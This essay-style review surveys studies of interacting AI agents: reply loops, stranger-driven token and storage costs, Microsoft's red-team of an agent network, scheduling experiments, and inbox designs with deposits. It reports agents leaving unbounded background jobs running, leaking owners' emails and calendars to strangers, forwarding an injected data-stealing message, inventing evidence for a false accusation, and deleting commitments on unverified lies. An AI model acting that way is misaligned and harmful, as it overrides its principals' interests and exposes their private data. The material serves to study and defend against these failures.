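The next request had no end point. The person asked Ash to record the time of its latest check in a file and watch whether the file went out of date, so every check would change the file. Ash avoided getting stuck in a loop by writing two small programs, one to update the file and one to watch it. It left both running in the background with nothing to end them and announced "Setup Complete!" When the person asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later. But it didn't stop the two programs, and it offered to build a version that could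 handle more files.

The person then asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux saw its own earlier messages in the channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare with the other copy's. Ash worked out what had gone wrong but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion on its own and ended the conversation.

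Finally, the person told both agents to respond whenever the other posted, giving their thoughts and asking a follow-up question. They started with a question about how agents should coordinate and ended up designing a coordination protocol, which nobody had asked for. Flux also scheduled a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash. Because every reply had to include a question, there was always something left to answer, so it is more surprising that the agents eventually stopped than that they kept going.

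### Nine days or one hour

In February, Shapira and colleagues reported that this last exchange had gone on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. After using the coding agent Claude Code to check the paper against the agents' logs (Shapira, 2026), they corrected the length in a later web edition to about an hour on 8 February. The agents themselves then ended the scheduled jobs that had kept the exchange going. The study ended on 17 February, nine days after the exchange began, so the original figure may have included time when the agents were no longer talking.

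The corrected account gives no token count, but 60,000 would be a small number even for nine days. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, they would cost 18 cents. The cost would be higher if the 60,000 tokens were only the messages and each agent reread the whole conversation before every reply. If there were 300 messages of 200 tokens each, the agents would have reread about 9 million tokens for $27, and few owners would notice even that.

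More importantly, the instructions contained nothing to end the exchange. Ash and Flux happened to stop on their own, but another pair of agents might have carried on. The jobs they left in the background could also cost more than the conversation did. If Flux's job woke it every half hour and each check used 10,000 tokens, it would use 480,000 tokens a day. That would cost $1.44, eight times the conversation's 18 cents, every day until somebody noticed. It is unclear from the paper whether Flux ended this job along with the others. Ash's two programs run without the model, so they would not appear on a token bill.

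It is hard to notice when agents are stuck in a loop. The owner had thought one conversation was a loop when a person was prompting it, and the team's first figure for the length of the real exchange was about 200 times too high. They were AI researchers with complete logs, so someone who uses an agent for errands and checks it once a day is unlikely to do better.

### Working for whoever asks

The loops were possible only because the agents took instructions from a person who didn't own them, as agents also did in other tests. Natalie Shapira asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to list, create and transfer files on their owner's machines, and they did most of what she asked, even when the request had no evident purpose and didn't benefit the owner. Another researcher, claiming to be running out of time, got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and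 then the full text of nine.

The agents refused requests that looked plainly suspicious. Doug would not arrange a meeting with its owner for a researcher it distrusted, although it revealed the owner's private email address when it refused. But an agent that helps any polite stranger still spends its owner's money on tokens, and a stranger with many small requests could run up a larger bill than Ash and Flux did.

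Shapira also showed that a stranger can use up an owner's storage. She asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each agent started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the email server stopped working. Neither agent had warned the owner that storage was filling up. Anyone can send ten such attachments, roughly 100 megabytes, for free in a few minutes, so this is an extreme case of the gap between c, the burden on the sender, and r, the burden on the recipient.

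### One message and six agents at Microsoft

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a larger test, on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each representing a person. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and it could then post in a public forum, message other agents, schedule meetings, send money and trade goods. By the time of the test, the agents had been talking to each other for weeks and had built up reputations.

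The platform had some basic safeguards. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts and could use their tools only a limited number of times. They also voted each other's contributions up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

In one test, an attacker sent a single message to one agent and then did nothing more. The message, presented as a game, asked the agent to send back private information about its principal and pass the request to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limit. The victims' principals paid for the more than 100 model calls this used, and the calls may also have kept their agents from other work by using up their tool budgets.

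The loop probably still cost little. If each call used 10,000 tokens, 100 calls would cost $3 at the price assumed earlier. But this loop ran much faster than the one between Ash and Flux. Without the action limit, it would have made about 12,000 calls in a day at the same rate and cost $360. The attacker would have paid for one message either way. When an agent emails a person, the sender pays for each email, but here the recipients also paid to send the message on.

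Microsoft chose instructions that would make the message spread, and a group of six agents is small. Some of the models on the platform were also old, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Microsoft reports that in its simulated marketplace, GPT-4o and other smaller models were vulnerable to planted instructions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. That suggests better models would help, but even GPT-5 struggled on the network. Because the two results come from different models in different tests, it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the network itself. A model that resists a planted instruction in a marketplace may still follow one from a familiar agent.

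### An accusation and 299 comments

In another test, the attacker got one agent to falsely claim in the forum that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to comment and vote. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that made the claim wrote 108 of those comments. Other agents invented supporting evidence. One called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. The person whose agent made the accusation had neither written nor approved it, and nothing in the forum pointed to the attacker.

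I find this result more worrying than the relayed message, because most of the 42 agents seem to have joined in without being asked.

An agent woke up, found a busy thread about a possible threat, and added to it, which made the thread busier for the next agent. An agent can also flood a forum when no attacker is involved, as Opus did on ClawPrint.

The posting delay seems to have done little. At one comment every half hour, 108 comments would take more than two days, so either the delay applied only to new posts or the argument lasted that long. A cap on each agent's comments would have restrained the agent that wrote 108, but the other 41 wrote fewer than five each on average. With a cap of five, the 42 agents could still have written 210 comments in total. A cap on each iLands agent would have left Jeff Sebo with the same problem.

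### Why nobody ended the exchanges

The length of an exchange depends heavily on how strong the agents' habit of answering is. As a simple model, suppose each message has a chance q of getting a reply. The average number of messages in an exchange is then

1 / (1 − q)

If agents answer 90% of messages, an exchange averages 10 messages. At 99% it averages 100, and if they answer everything it never ends. So staying silent slightly more often can save many messages. The instructions to Ash and Flux, and the request that went round Microsoft's platform, both pushed the reply rate close to 100% by making the next message part of the task. Experiments on scheduling meetings have found that cooperating agents can reach that rate without such instructions, by acknowledging each other's acknowledgements.

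Deciding to stay silent isn't always enough to end an exchange. In another of the lab's tests, a researcher berated Ash for publishing people's names without their consent. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered again whenever somebody new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that it had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed, because the harness kept sending it messages to process.

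The agents also couldn't see enough of an exchange to detect that it had become a loop. In Microsoft's relay, each agent received a message and passed it on, which looked like a small favour from its position. A person would have had to trace the messages between all six agents to see the loop.

In another of Microsoft's tests, an attacker asked one agent to befriend another and report what it learned. The first agent wrote its own request, which was warmer and more detailed than the attacker's, and over five messages the second agent gave it sensitive personal information about its principal. Neither the second agent nor its principal could tell from those messages that somebody else had asked for the information. In other tests, agents passed false security alerts to their own principals. A stranger can therefore reach a person through an agent that person trusts, even if the person would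 have deleted an email from the stranger.

Nobody was responsible for ending these exchanges. The person who started one had no reason to stop it and wasn't paying for it, and the agents were doing what they had been asked to do. The owners could have stopped it at once, but only if they knew about it. Ash's case shows how much more influence an owner could have than someone else. Ash spent over an hour promising the researcher who berated it that it would leave the chat server, but when its owner said it could stay, it agreed immediately.

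### Which safeguards worked

Of the three safeguards on Microsoft's platform, only the action limit clearly ended a loop. But the agents first had to use up an allowance that their principals presumably wanted for something else, and such a limit will also stop an agent in the middle of useful work. The reputation scores may have made the false accusation worse, since the votes went against the agent that questioned it. Scores that agents give each other reflect what the voters believe, and most of them seem to have believed the rumour.

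Microsoft Research recommends more specific measures, including limiting how many times a message can be passed on and how fast agents can send, quarantining messages that seem to be spreading, and recording which agent told what to whom. With a limit of three agents, the relayed request would have reached half of the test group and stopped. Email servers already use a similar count to catch mail loops, but they pass on the message they received. An agent may rewrite the message, as the agent that befriended another did, and the rewritten version looks like a new message with a count of zero. The platform would therefore have to keep the count itself and work out which messages were based on earlier ones.

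Limits on forwarding wouldn't have ended the conversation between Ash and Flux, because every message in it was new. A maximum number of turns would have, though it has to be high enough for agents that are making progress. The background jobs are easier to stop. If the harness had given every scheduled job and background program an expiry date, and renewed it only with the owner's approval, the ones that Ash and Flux set up would have ended by themselves. Hardly any useful work would be lost, since owners could renew the jobs they still wanted.

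Consulting other agents is a weaker protection than it seems. Microsoft's attacker set up three accounts with official-sounding names, and each told the victims that the other two could confirm its story. Many agents checked, found that the accounts agreed, and handed over information. Some refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential." In the university study, Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They then confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen, but this check would have given the same answer if the account really had been stolen.

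Some agents did become more careful without anyone telling them to. On Microsoft's platform, one agent began posting warnings about suspicious content, though it had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later borrowed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and newcomers picked up the same norms before anyone had tried to attack them. Only a few agents started this, and Microsoft gives no figures for how much less often the attacks succeeded afterwards.

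Shapira asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel, Doug recognised the request and warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira replied that it would stop complying. But the team found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira may well have lost it when the conversation dropped out of its context.

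These defences are encouraging, but they spread the same way the false accusation did, through agents reading and repeating other agents' posts. Ash was falsely accused in this way. Shapira had given Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. After Ash described the episode on Moltbook, the social network for agents, an agent from outside the lab put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing Shapira's password.

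## Scheduling a meeting: why honest agents exchange hundreds of messages

Shapira and colleagues were hoping for a loop when a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's every message. Agents can also exchange far too many messages when nobody provokes them and everyone wants the same thing. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents booked meetings at a university. In one version, a student's agent and a professor's agent exchanged 162 messages on average, though two people could settle the matter in about four.

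### The experiments

The University of Washington team studied agents that work for different principals and can't see each other's calendars. In one task, students' agents tried to book time with a professor, and in another, the professor's agent had to find a time for a group of teaching assistants. The researchers varied the number of participants from one student to seven people and ran each setting ten times.

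In one configuration, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the other, the professor's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest on GPT-5.4.

They also compared three ways of messaging. In the first, agents wrote to each other privately, and each conversation had its own session and therefore its own context. In the second, agents wrote privately but kept all their conversations in one shared session. In the third, they posted to a group channel that everyone read.

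Ten runs are enough to detect a big effect. A rise from no successes to nine is very unlikely to be luck, but a rise from seven to nine easily could be.

### Thanking each other after the booking

Booking a meeting can take four messages. The student's agent asks for a meeting, the professor's agent offers a time, the student's agent accepts and the professor's agent confirms. The student's agent then sends a thank-you message. The harness delivers it like any other message, which starts the professor's model again, and the model sends a polite reply. That reply starts the student's agent again. The meeting is already in both calendars and neither agent has anything left to do, but the harness doesn't end the conversation when the booking is complete.

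In this way the two agents reached an average of 162 messages in one configuration, against 19 in the other. The configurations differed only in the professor's agent, so changing one side of the conversation altered its length more than eightfold. The earlier model of reply rates can be adapted to a pair in which the student's agent always answers and the professor's agent stays silent with chance s each time it receives a message. If the student's agent writes first, the average number of messages is

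(2 − s) / s

The exchange averages 19 messages if the professor's agent stays silent one time in ten, and 159 if it stays silent one time in 80. These rates are rough because the real exchanges also included the messages needed for the booking, but a small difference in how often an agent stays silent could account for most of the gap.

The two configurations differ even more in cost because the agents reread earlier messages. At 100 tokens a message, the two agents together reread about 17,000 tokens in a 19-message exchange and about 1.3 million in a 162-message exchange. At the $3 per million tokens assumed earlier, rereading costs 5 cents in the shorter exchange and almost $4 in the longer one. The student and the professor share the bill, although neither gets anything for the last 150 or so messages.

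Developers have known about this problem for years. *MARG* (2024) describes a system in which a leader agent and several workers reviewed scientific papers. When they had finished, the leader would thank the workers, they would reply "you're welcome", and it would thank them for their responses. The harness ran a model on every message the leader sent, so the workers could not stay silent. These exchanges usually decayed into exact repeats. When the harness detected a repeat, it told the agent not to send the message again. A model that varied the wording of its thanks slightly would get past that check.

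Agents can also start thanking each other before they have finished a task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), two small models that were supposed to debate uniforms began praising each other's thoughtfulness, and the debate stopped advancing. In a debate about New Year's resolutions, Claude Haiku responded to the repetition by writing that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern". Recognizing the repetition is useful, but announcing it gives the other agent another message to answer.

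According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a loop becomes endless when no effective limit covers the path that keeps it going. Common agent frameworks already offer limits. For example, OpenAI's can stop an agent after a set number of turns. But a limit on one run of one agent won't stop a long exchange of thanks, because each thank-you is a separate short run, so the limit has to count the messages in the conversation.

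A clear signal that the work is finished would also help. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) includes a scheduling task whose prompt has a traveller's agent write "Stop!" on the first line once it is certain that all the meetings are set, then list who is meeting whom, when and where. A harness can recognise that line and deliver no further messages. The list is also more useful than a thank-you, since the other agents' principals can compare it with their calendars.

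### Separate conversations

When a meeting involves more people, an agent has to combine what it learns from each of them. Suppose the professor's agent asks seven teaching assistants about Wednesday at 10, in seven private conversations, each in its own session. Six can come, but the seventh can only make Thursday, so in that session the agent agrees to move the meeting. The other six sessions have no record of this, so the agent keeps confirming Wednesday in them, and the meeting fails even though each conversation makes sense on its own.

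In one configuration, no run with seven participants succeeded while agents kept their conversations separate. A shared session raised the success rate to 90% because the model could read everything the others had told it in one place, although its scheduling ability had not improved.

A shared session has drawbacks. The context grows with every conversation, so each reply takes more computation. It also contains one student's reasons for being unavailable while the model writes to another student. Chugh and colleagues consider how to handle several conversations at once efficiently an unsolved problem, and they leave open whether developers should train this ability into models or build it into harnesses.

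### Talking over each other

In a group channel, everyone reads the same messages, so there is less to combine. Group messaging cut the number of messages by a factor of 20 to 25 in one configuration and 3 to 10 in the other. Asking seven people privately, getting their answers and confirming a time takes 21 messages, while in a group it takes nine, because the question and the confirmation are each sent once. That explains a little more than a halving. The rest presumably came from shorter exchanges, since an agent in a group can't exchange thanks in seven separate conversations.

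But group messaging didn't always raise the success rate, because the agents talked over each other. A model doesn't see messages that arrive while it is writing, so it may answer a question that someone has already settled or reopened.

Suppose the professor's agent proposes Wednesday at 10 to the agents of two assistants, Ana and Ben, and both start writing at once. Ana's agent posts that she teaches then and suggests Thursday at 2. Ben's agent, which started before that message appeared, posts that Wednesday is fine and that it has put the meeting in his calendar. The professor's agent has read only Ana's objection, so it proposes Thursday. Meanwhile, Ana's agent has read Ben's acceptance and offers to move her class so that Wednesday can go ahead. Although each agent responded reasonably to what it had read, the professor's agent is now proposing Thursday, Ana's agent is accepting Wednesday,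 and Ben has an entry in his calendar for a meeting that may not happen.

In the experiment, the harness put messages into a common order after the agents had written them. That gives everyone the same record, but too late to change what the agents wrote. Even if a harness discarded Ben's outdated reply, his calendar entry would remain.

The obvious solution is to let one agent speak at a time. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) compares simulations in which agents reply in parallel, each knowing only what happened in previous rounds, with simulations in which they take turns. Taking turns keeps the history consistent, but agents that think only when their turn comes can't change their minds while listening. This is a serious flaw when simulating how people persuade each other, but matters much less when scheduling a meeting. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a simulated office staffed by agents, turn-taking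 and explicit mentions determine who speaks next in a meeting. Recording an agreement in the meeting notes doesn't approve it, so an agent has to do that in a separate action.

### Scheduling with a few messages each

Agents can schedule meetings with far fewer messages. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents private calendars with 16 slots each and had them schedule five meetings in a row, each with three participants. Each participant sent about three or four messages per successfully scheduled meeting, compared with roughly 80 in the 162-message exchanges. The agents scheduled 77% to 93% of their meetings, depending on the model and the kind of calendar. Some of the models were small, such as GPT-5.4 Mini, so better models probably don't explain the difference.

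The harness is a better explanation, because it guarded against all the failures described so far. Agents took turns, and each received its new messages before writing. Each agent kept one thread for all its conversations. An agent with nothing to add could pass by returning an empty list of actions. The harness limited the number of turns and, on the last one, told agents not to ask open-ended questions. The conversation then closed and each agent submitted its booking separately, so no agent could send thanks for the booking afterwards. But Zou and colleagues didn't remove these features one at a time, and their task differs from the university one, so it is unclear which feature saved the most messages.

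Writing more didn't reliably produce better schedules. In some trials, certain errands were much more disruptive to move than others, and an agent had to tell the others this for the group to choose well. GPT-5.4 Mini sent about as many messages as the other models, but it mentioned its own disruption or constraints in only about 6% of cases, against 29% for the others, and it ended up with the most unnecessary disruption. A good scheduling agent has to share the relevant facts before it stops sending messages.

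Zou and colleagues also tested ordinary programs that exchange messages in a fixed format, without a language model. The table gives results for calendars in which moving any appointment carried the same penalty.

| Method | What a participant reveals | Meetings scheduled | Messages per participant for each meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Whatever the model chooses to write | 77–93% | 3.0–3.5 |
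| IMAP | The cost of using every slot | 100% | 2.0 |
| SD-MAP | Whether a proposed slot is possible | 62% | 7.5 |

In IMAP, one participant asks the others how inconvenient each slot would be, adds up the answers and announces the slot with the lowest total. It is quick and never failed, but everyone has to disclose a good deal about their whole calendar. SD-MAP protects people's calendars much better, but it needs more messages and fails more often. A language model can in principle do something more sensible than either, such as explaining that Wednesday would be awkward without describing the rest of the week. But for a routine meeting among colleagues who already share their calendars, the conversation seems to add little.

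### One uncooperative agent

In further tests, Chugh and colleagues made some of the agents obstructive or dishonest. One teaching assistant's agent stalled by raising a conflict or asking to postpone the meeting. When every agent ran on GPT-5.4, the professor's agent often booked the meeting with the available assistants, then cancelled it after the objection. When the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, it often booked nothing while it waited for the professor to decide whether to go ahead. Both responses are defensible because the instructions left it unclear who could postpone a meeting, but one agent could hold up all the others just by asking. In a better run, the professor's agent kept Wednesday's booking while it asked the professor whether to postpone.

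Other agents pressed the professor's agent to give up an earlier commitment. Some threatened to report the professor to the department, and others just asked it to accommodate them. Both approaches worked. The GPT-5.4 agent moved the commitment or booked over it, while the Claude agent cut short the professor's attendance.

Agents also passed on lies that their principals had given them, such as a claim that an earlier commitment had been cancelled. In one run the professor's agent asked for verification and offered another time, but in another it deleted the commitment and booked the student's meeting. Some agents acted on such a claim even after recognising that nobody had verified it. The lies succeeded more often in the configuration that used only GPT-5.4, but the researchers had refined their attacks against that configuration before trying them on the other. The difference is therefore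 weak evidence that Claude is harder to deceive.

The professor's agent was least careful with requests that looked ordinary. Several students' agents each asked about the professor's availability, intending to combine the answers and reconstruct the whole week. In every run, in both configurations, the professor's agent disclosed free times and named the commitments that filled the other times. A scheduling agent has to reveal some free times, but it doesn't need to tell students what the professor is doing the rest of the week. Some reconstructions failed, but only because agents made mistakes in reporting, relaying or recording what they had learned.

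In a more sinister test, an agent asked an acquaintance's agent to invite someone to a gathering without saying who was behind the invitation. Agents often refused to take part, and in one run the acquaintance's agent revealed who was behind it. In another run, the target booked the gathering without learning who had arranged it. Frequent refusal isn't good enough, because a scheduling agent fooled this way could put the person it works for in physical danger.

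In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents were similarly accommodating when only two took part. They almost always booked the meeting, but often at a time that suited the other side. Agents other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with a requester who pushed for bad times or probed for private details. Explicit instructions to consult every source and argue for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest improvement of any model. Microsoft still considers the results well short of what a trustworthy representative should achieve.

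### Five layers and a contract

Chugh and colleagues propose giving each agent a five-layer "social harness" to manage its dealings with other agents. It would work alongside the agent's personal harness, which holds the principal's private information and handles communication with the principal. The researchers didn't test this design, so the argument for it depends on how well each layer matches a failure.

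| Layer | What it would do | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sign messages so that recipients can check which agent sent them and for whom | Impersonation, and one person posing as many agents |
| Ordered messaging | Settle who speaks next before any model starts writing | Agents talking over each other |
| Personal firewall | Check messages against the principal's policies and the sender's authority | Pressure and false claims |
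| Shared norms | Specify who may speak, about what, and when to stop | Endless thanks, and stalling |
| Institutions | Investigate signed records afterwards and withdraw access from offenders | Collusion, and lies that nobody could detect at the time |

Nobody in the scheduling tests needed to impersonate anyone. The identity layer is meant to stop attacks like the one on Microsoft's platform, where three accounts with official-sounding names vouched for each other. Signatures don't show whether a sender is honest, so the design also needs firewalls.

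The ordered-messaging layer would add group operations that existing protocols don't provide. A2A, for example, only carries messages between pairs of agents. With the new operations, one agent could "gather" an answer from every participant and "multicast" the result to all of them. For actions that an agent can't undo, the harness would call a model only after the group had agreed on the next speaker. Under this rule, Ben's agent would have read Ana's objection before changing his calendar. The harness also has to guarantee every agent a turn eventually, or a hostile agent could keep the others from speaking.

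A firewall would first check that a message has the right form, then have a model examine its meaning in a separate context, without access to the agent's tools or private information. This check could stop a claim that the professor's other commitment has been cancelled, if the student has no authority to make it. The firewall also covers outgoing messages, so an agent could use it to avoid naming the professor's commitments.

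Shared norms could be written as a contract, a formal set of rules for one kind of task. A contract for the teaching assistants' meeting might let the organiser ask each assistant once for possible times, proceed if five of seven can come, book the slot, send one confirmation and close the conversation. It might also allow only the professor to postpone, so that a request for a delay from an assistant's agent could not cancel anything. The firewall could discard a thank-you that arrived after the confirmation without running the model. With seven assistants, the exchange would take nine messages.

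Before anyone uses such a contract, programmers can check that the exchange always finishes and can't end in an unwanted state such as a double booking, and work out how many messages it needs. They can't do this with an instruction like "be helpful but concise". But a contract covers only what its author foresaw. If an assistant falls ill after the conversation closes, the agents need a way to reopen it, which a stalling agent will then try to use. Chugh and colleagues also leave open who would write the contracts, and suggest that people, agents or a program working from a description of the task might do it.

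Institutions would deal with what an individual agent can't see. The professor's agent received several plausible questions about availability but had no access to the students' private messages about them. An investigator with signed records of all the conversations could have worked out what the students were doing, but only after the students had the calendar. These records would also contain many innocent people's appointments, so somebody would have to decide who may read them. Chugh and colleagues leave such questions to future work on governance.

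No layer is dedicated to the problem of separate conversations. That is awkward, because the largest improvement in the experiments, from 0% to 90%, came from changing how an agent organises its own context. Chugh and colleagues acknowledge that the inside of the harness will have to develop along with the outside.

The layers would also add delay and expense. Agents that speak in turn have to wait for each other, and a firewall that uses a model to examine messages adds a delay and a charge for each one. This seems excessive for scheduling a half-hour meeting between a student and a professor, who could get most of the benefit from a rule about when their agents should stop. The layers would be easier to justify for agents that can sign contracts or spend large sums.

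### Would better models be enough?

Chugh and colleagues argue that better models alone won't make agents collaborate well. Yet with one student and one professor, changing only the professor's agent changed the number of messages by a factor of eight. The better configuration still took 19 messages for a task that needs about four. By the earlier formula, a model that stayed silent half the time would bring the average down to three. Developers could probably train a model to do at least that well after a completed booking, if the harness lets it stay silent.

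Training might also help agents stop disclosing information too early and agreeing too readily. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) attributes both failures to habits carried over from ordinary training, and proposes training agents specifically to represent a user. An agent with better habits wouldn't tell a student what the professor's commitments are, even if the harness allowed it.

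Other failures depend less on the model. No model can read a message before it is finished, although a good one could notice the confusion over Wednesday and Thursday and sort it out, as people do in group chats. Nor can a model tell from a message alone whether the sender is allowed to change a deadline. Somebody has to tell it that an instructor's agent may have that authority and a student's agent usually doesn't. Better models would also help dishonest principals write more convincing lies.

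A useful next experiment would repeat the one-student test, changing only the harness so that it closes the conversation once the same meeting is in both calendars. If both configurations then finished in four or five messages, preventing the long exchanges would require neither a better model nor most of the five layers. The researchers could then add group messaging, turn-taking and firewalls one at a time in the harder tests to find out which are worth keeping.

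## Letting the recipient decide what to read: experiments with agent inboxes

When a student's agent thanked a professor's agent for a booking, the harness immediately ran the professor's model on the thank-you. Engineers call this push, because the sender decides when a message enters the recipient's context. Under pull, the message waits outside the context, using no tokens, until the recipient's own rules select it.

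Some programmers already have their agents fetch messages instead of being interrupted by them. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a workspace where teams of Claude Code agents do this. An agent checks its inbox on demand, sorts the waiting tasks from oldest to newest, and asks its user to confirm them before starting. That order suits colleagues, since a later task may depend on an earlier one, but in an inbox open to strangers it would let anyone who sent enough messages fill the queue.

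*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, published in October 2026 by Karthik Sreedhar and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is about inboxes that receive more messages than an agent can read.

### A queue, two limits and four rules

In the model, each agent has a queue of waiting messages, Q, and a context, K. Fixed rules first reject messages from blocked senders or in unwanted categories, without calling the language model. At each step the agent then reads at most b messages from the queue, and its context can hold at most C tokens:

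A = R(Q), where A contains at most b messages

new K = M(K and A together), where the new K has at most C tokens

R is the agent's rule for reading and M is its rule for remembering. They are separate because an agent can read a refusal and forget it before making its next proposal. The recipient also sets d, a refundable deposit that moves a message up the queue, and V, a limit on what its replies may disclose.

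| The recipient decides | Under push | One alternative under pull |
|---|---|---|
| What to read (R) | Messages in order of arrival | Messages with deposits first |
| What to keep (M) | The newest messages | Whole conversations |
| What a sender risks (d) | Nothing | A deposit, returned if the recipient reads and answers |
| What a reply may disclose (V) | Anything | Yes or no, perhaps with one condition |

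Senders can't see the rules a recipient uses to select requests. If a request expires before those rules select it, the sender gets no answer and may never learn why.

### Twenty meetings at once

To test memory, Sreedhar and colleagues had an agent organise between 2 and 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees. After two rounds of replies, they picked an unfinished meeting at random, asked the agent for new times, and checked whether it proposed any that an invitee had already rejected. They collected 100 decisions for each setting, using a version of GPT-5.6.

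| What the agent kept, with 20 meetings under way | Proposals that repeated a rejected time |
|---|---|
| Every reply | About 11% |
| Conversations that the model chose to keep | 58% |
| The most recently active conversations, whole | 80% |
| The newest messages (push) | 97% |

With two meetings, all the rules did about equally well. With twenty meetings, dropping messages by age left the agent with fragments of many conversations. It might still have Ben's acceptance of Thursday but not Ana's refusal, and so propose Thursday again. Keeping every reply avoided this but used 10.5 times as many tokens as giving the model only the conversation it needed.

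The 97% has more to do with forgetting than with delivery. In the experiment, the agents with limited memory had to choose what to keep before they knew which meeting would come up, and they lost the rest. Fetching the right conversation worked as well as keeping everything, which is a good reason to store messages outside the context, whoever decides when the model first sees them. A harness could push every message to the model on arrival and still save a copy on disk, sorted by meeting, for the agent to fetch when it returns to that meeting.

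An agent that receives invitations has a different problem, because it must remember what it has promised in its other conversations. Even when it could see every earlier reply, the model offered a time it had already promised to someone else in 60% to 69% of cases. A short list of promised hours reduced this to 28% with 20 invitations. An agent with a calendar tool should probably check it before answering instead of searching its old messages.

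### Finding ten agents among thousands

The experiments on unwanted messages used a different task. In a simulated society of 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 agents, 24 shared a private interest, and one agent had to find ten of them before its request expired. At every size, it found about 60% of the 24 when recipients read messages with deposits first and it could use a directory or a matching service to find out whom to ask, but none when recipients read messages in order of arrival.

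That zero was built into the test. Sreedhar and colleagues say they deliberately included enough junk that an agent reading in arrival order would never reach a genuine request. The comparison shows that deposits can get genuine requests read despite a flood of junk, but it does not measure how often real agents face such a flood.

The test was also easy for deposits because only genuine requests carried them. Any other reliable mark of a genuine request would have worked as well. The models sometimes failed to recognise a request that matched their interests, which probably explains the missing 40%, since deposits did as well as unlimited reading in a related test.

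It is also unsurprising that the result held from 1,000 agents to 16,000, because each inbox received comparable traffic and the number of matching agents stayed at 24 at every size. Agents that saw identical information shared one model answer to save money, so a run with 16,000 agents needed only 6 to 23 model calls. A single wrong answer therefore applied to every agent that shared it. This may be why only about half the societies formed a group of ten, even though 60% of the 24 matching agents is more than 14.

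### Requests that pass through other agents

Agents often don't know whom to ask, so they ask an acquaintance to pass a request on. Sreedhar and colleagues simulated this on a real 1,005-member network of email contacts. A requester wrote to four agents, each of which could forward the request to two more, for up to four or five steps. For comparison, another requester used a directory to write directly to the best matches.

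The researchers then varied how many agents read messages with deposits first. The rest read in order of arrival and, with so much junk, never saw the request. Suppose a share f of agents use deposits and a request has to get through h inboxes. If adoption is random, the chance that it gets through them all is

f^h

Forwarded requests took 3.7 steps on average when everyone used deposits. The last column applies the formula to that average, so it is only a rough check.

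| Agents that use deposits | Found directly | Found by forwarding | f^3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| 75% | 73% | 28% | 34% |

The middle columns show what each search found as a percentage of what it found when all agents used deposits. When half the agents used them, direct search found 42% as much and forwarded search only 5%. The formula gives values close to these, so most of the loss can be explained by a search having several successive chances to fail.

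An overcautious filter does similar damage. When agents sorted messages into folders and ignored what looked like junk, direct searches under heavy traffic found 21% to 26% of what agents with unlimited attention would have found, and forwarded searches found 4% to 10%. Losses continued after the researchers removed the junk, because the model often mistook genuine requests for junk. Limiting what agents forward would have stopped the chain message on Microsoft's platform, but every such limit also makes it harder to reach a stranger through a friend.

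### Choosing from 32 messages

In a fairer test of deposits, an agent received 32 messages, one of which mattered, and could read 4, 8 or 16 of them. Eight of the unwanted messages also carried deposits.

| How the agent chose | Found it with 4 reads | With 8 reads | With 16 reads | Tokens with 4 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% | 21% | 53% | 500 |
| Closest match to its published interests | 49% | 53% | 81% | 410 |
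| Deposits first | 39% | 92% | 100% | 434 |
| The model picked from one line per message | 77% | 79% | 96% | 1,177 |

The results for deposits are about what an agent would get by choosing at random among the nine messages that carried one. Reading four of the nine would turn up the right message 44% of the time, and reading eight would turn it up 89% of the time. The deposits narrowed 32 messages to nine but didn't help in choosing among those nine. The model could tell them apart, but choosing took more tokens than the 740 needed to read all 32 messages.

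That last comparison would have a different result for ordinary email. The test messages added only about 16 tokens each, so a one-line summary was hardly shorter than the message. With emails of 500 tokens, reading all 32 would take at least 16,000 tokens, and choosing from one-line summaries would take far fewer. But the summaries come from messages written by strangers, who could word them to manipulate the model. Sreedhar and colleagues didn't test that.

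Reading less can also improve an agent's answers. With 32 extra messages in its context, the small model GPT-5.4 Mini answered correctly 77% of the time, down from 93% without them. Selecting eight messages to read recovered much of the lost accuracy and used less than half the tokens. Larger models lost little accuracy from the extra messages, so for them the benefit of selecting is mainly that it saves tokens.

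### What a deposit costs two kinds of sender

If a sender attaches a deposit of d to each message, and recipients answer a share a of them, the average cost per message is

(1 − a) × d

For example, the deposit might be 20 cents, the value of the 30 seconds a person was assumed to spend on an unwanted email. One sender might write to ten people and get nine answers, while another writes to 10,000 strangers and gets ten answers.

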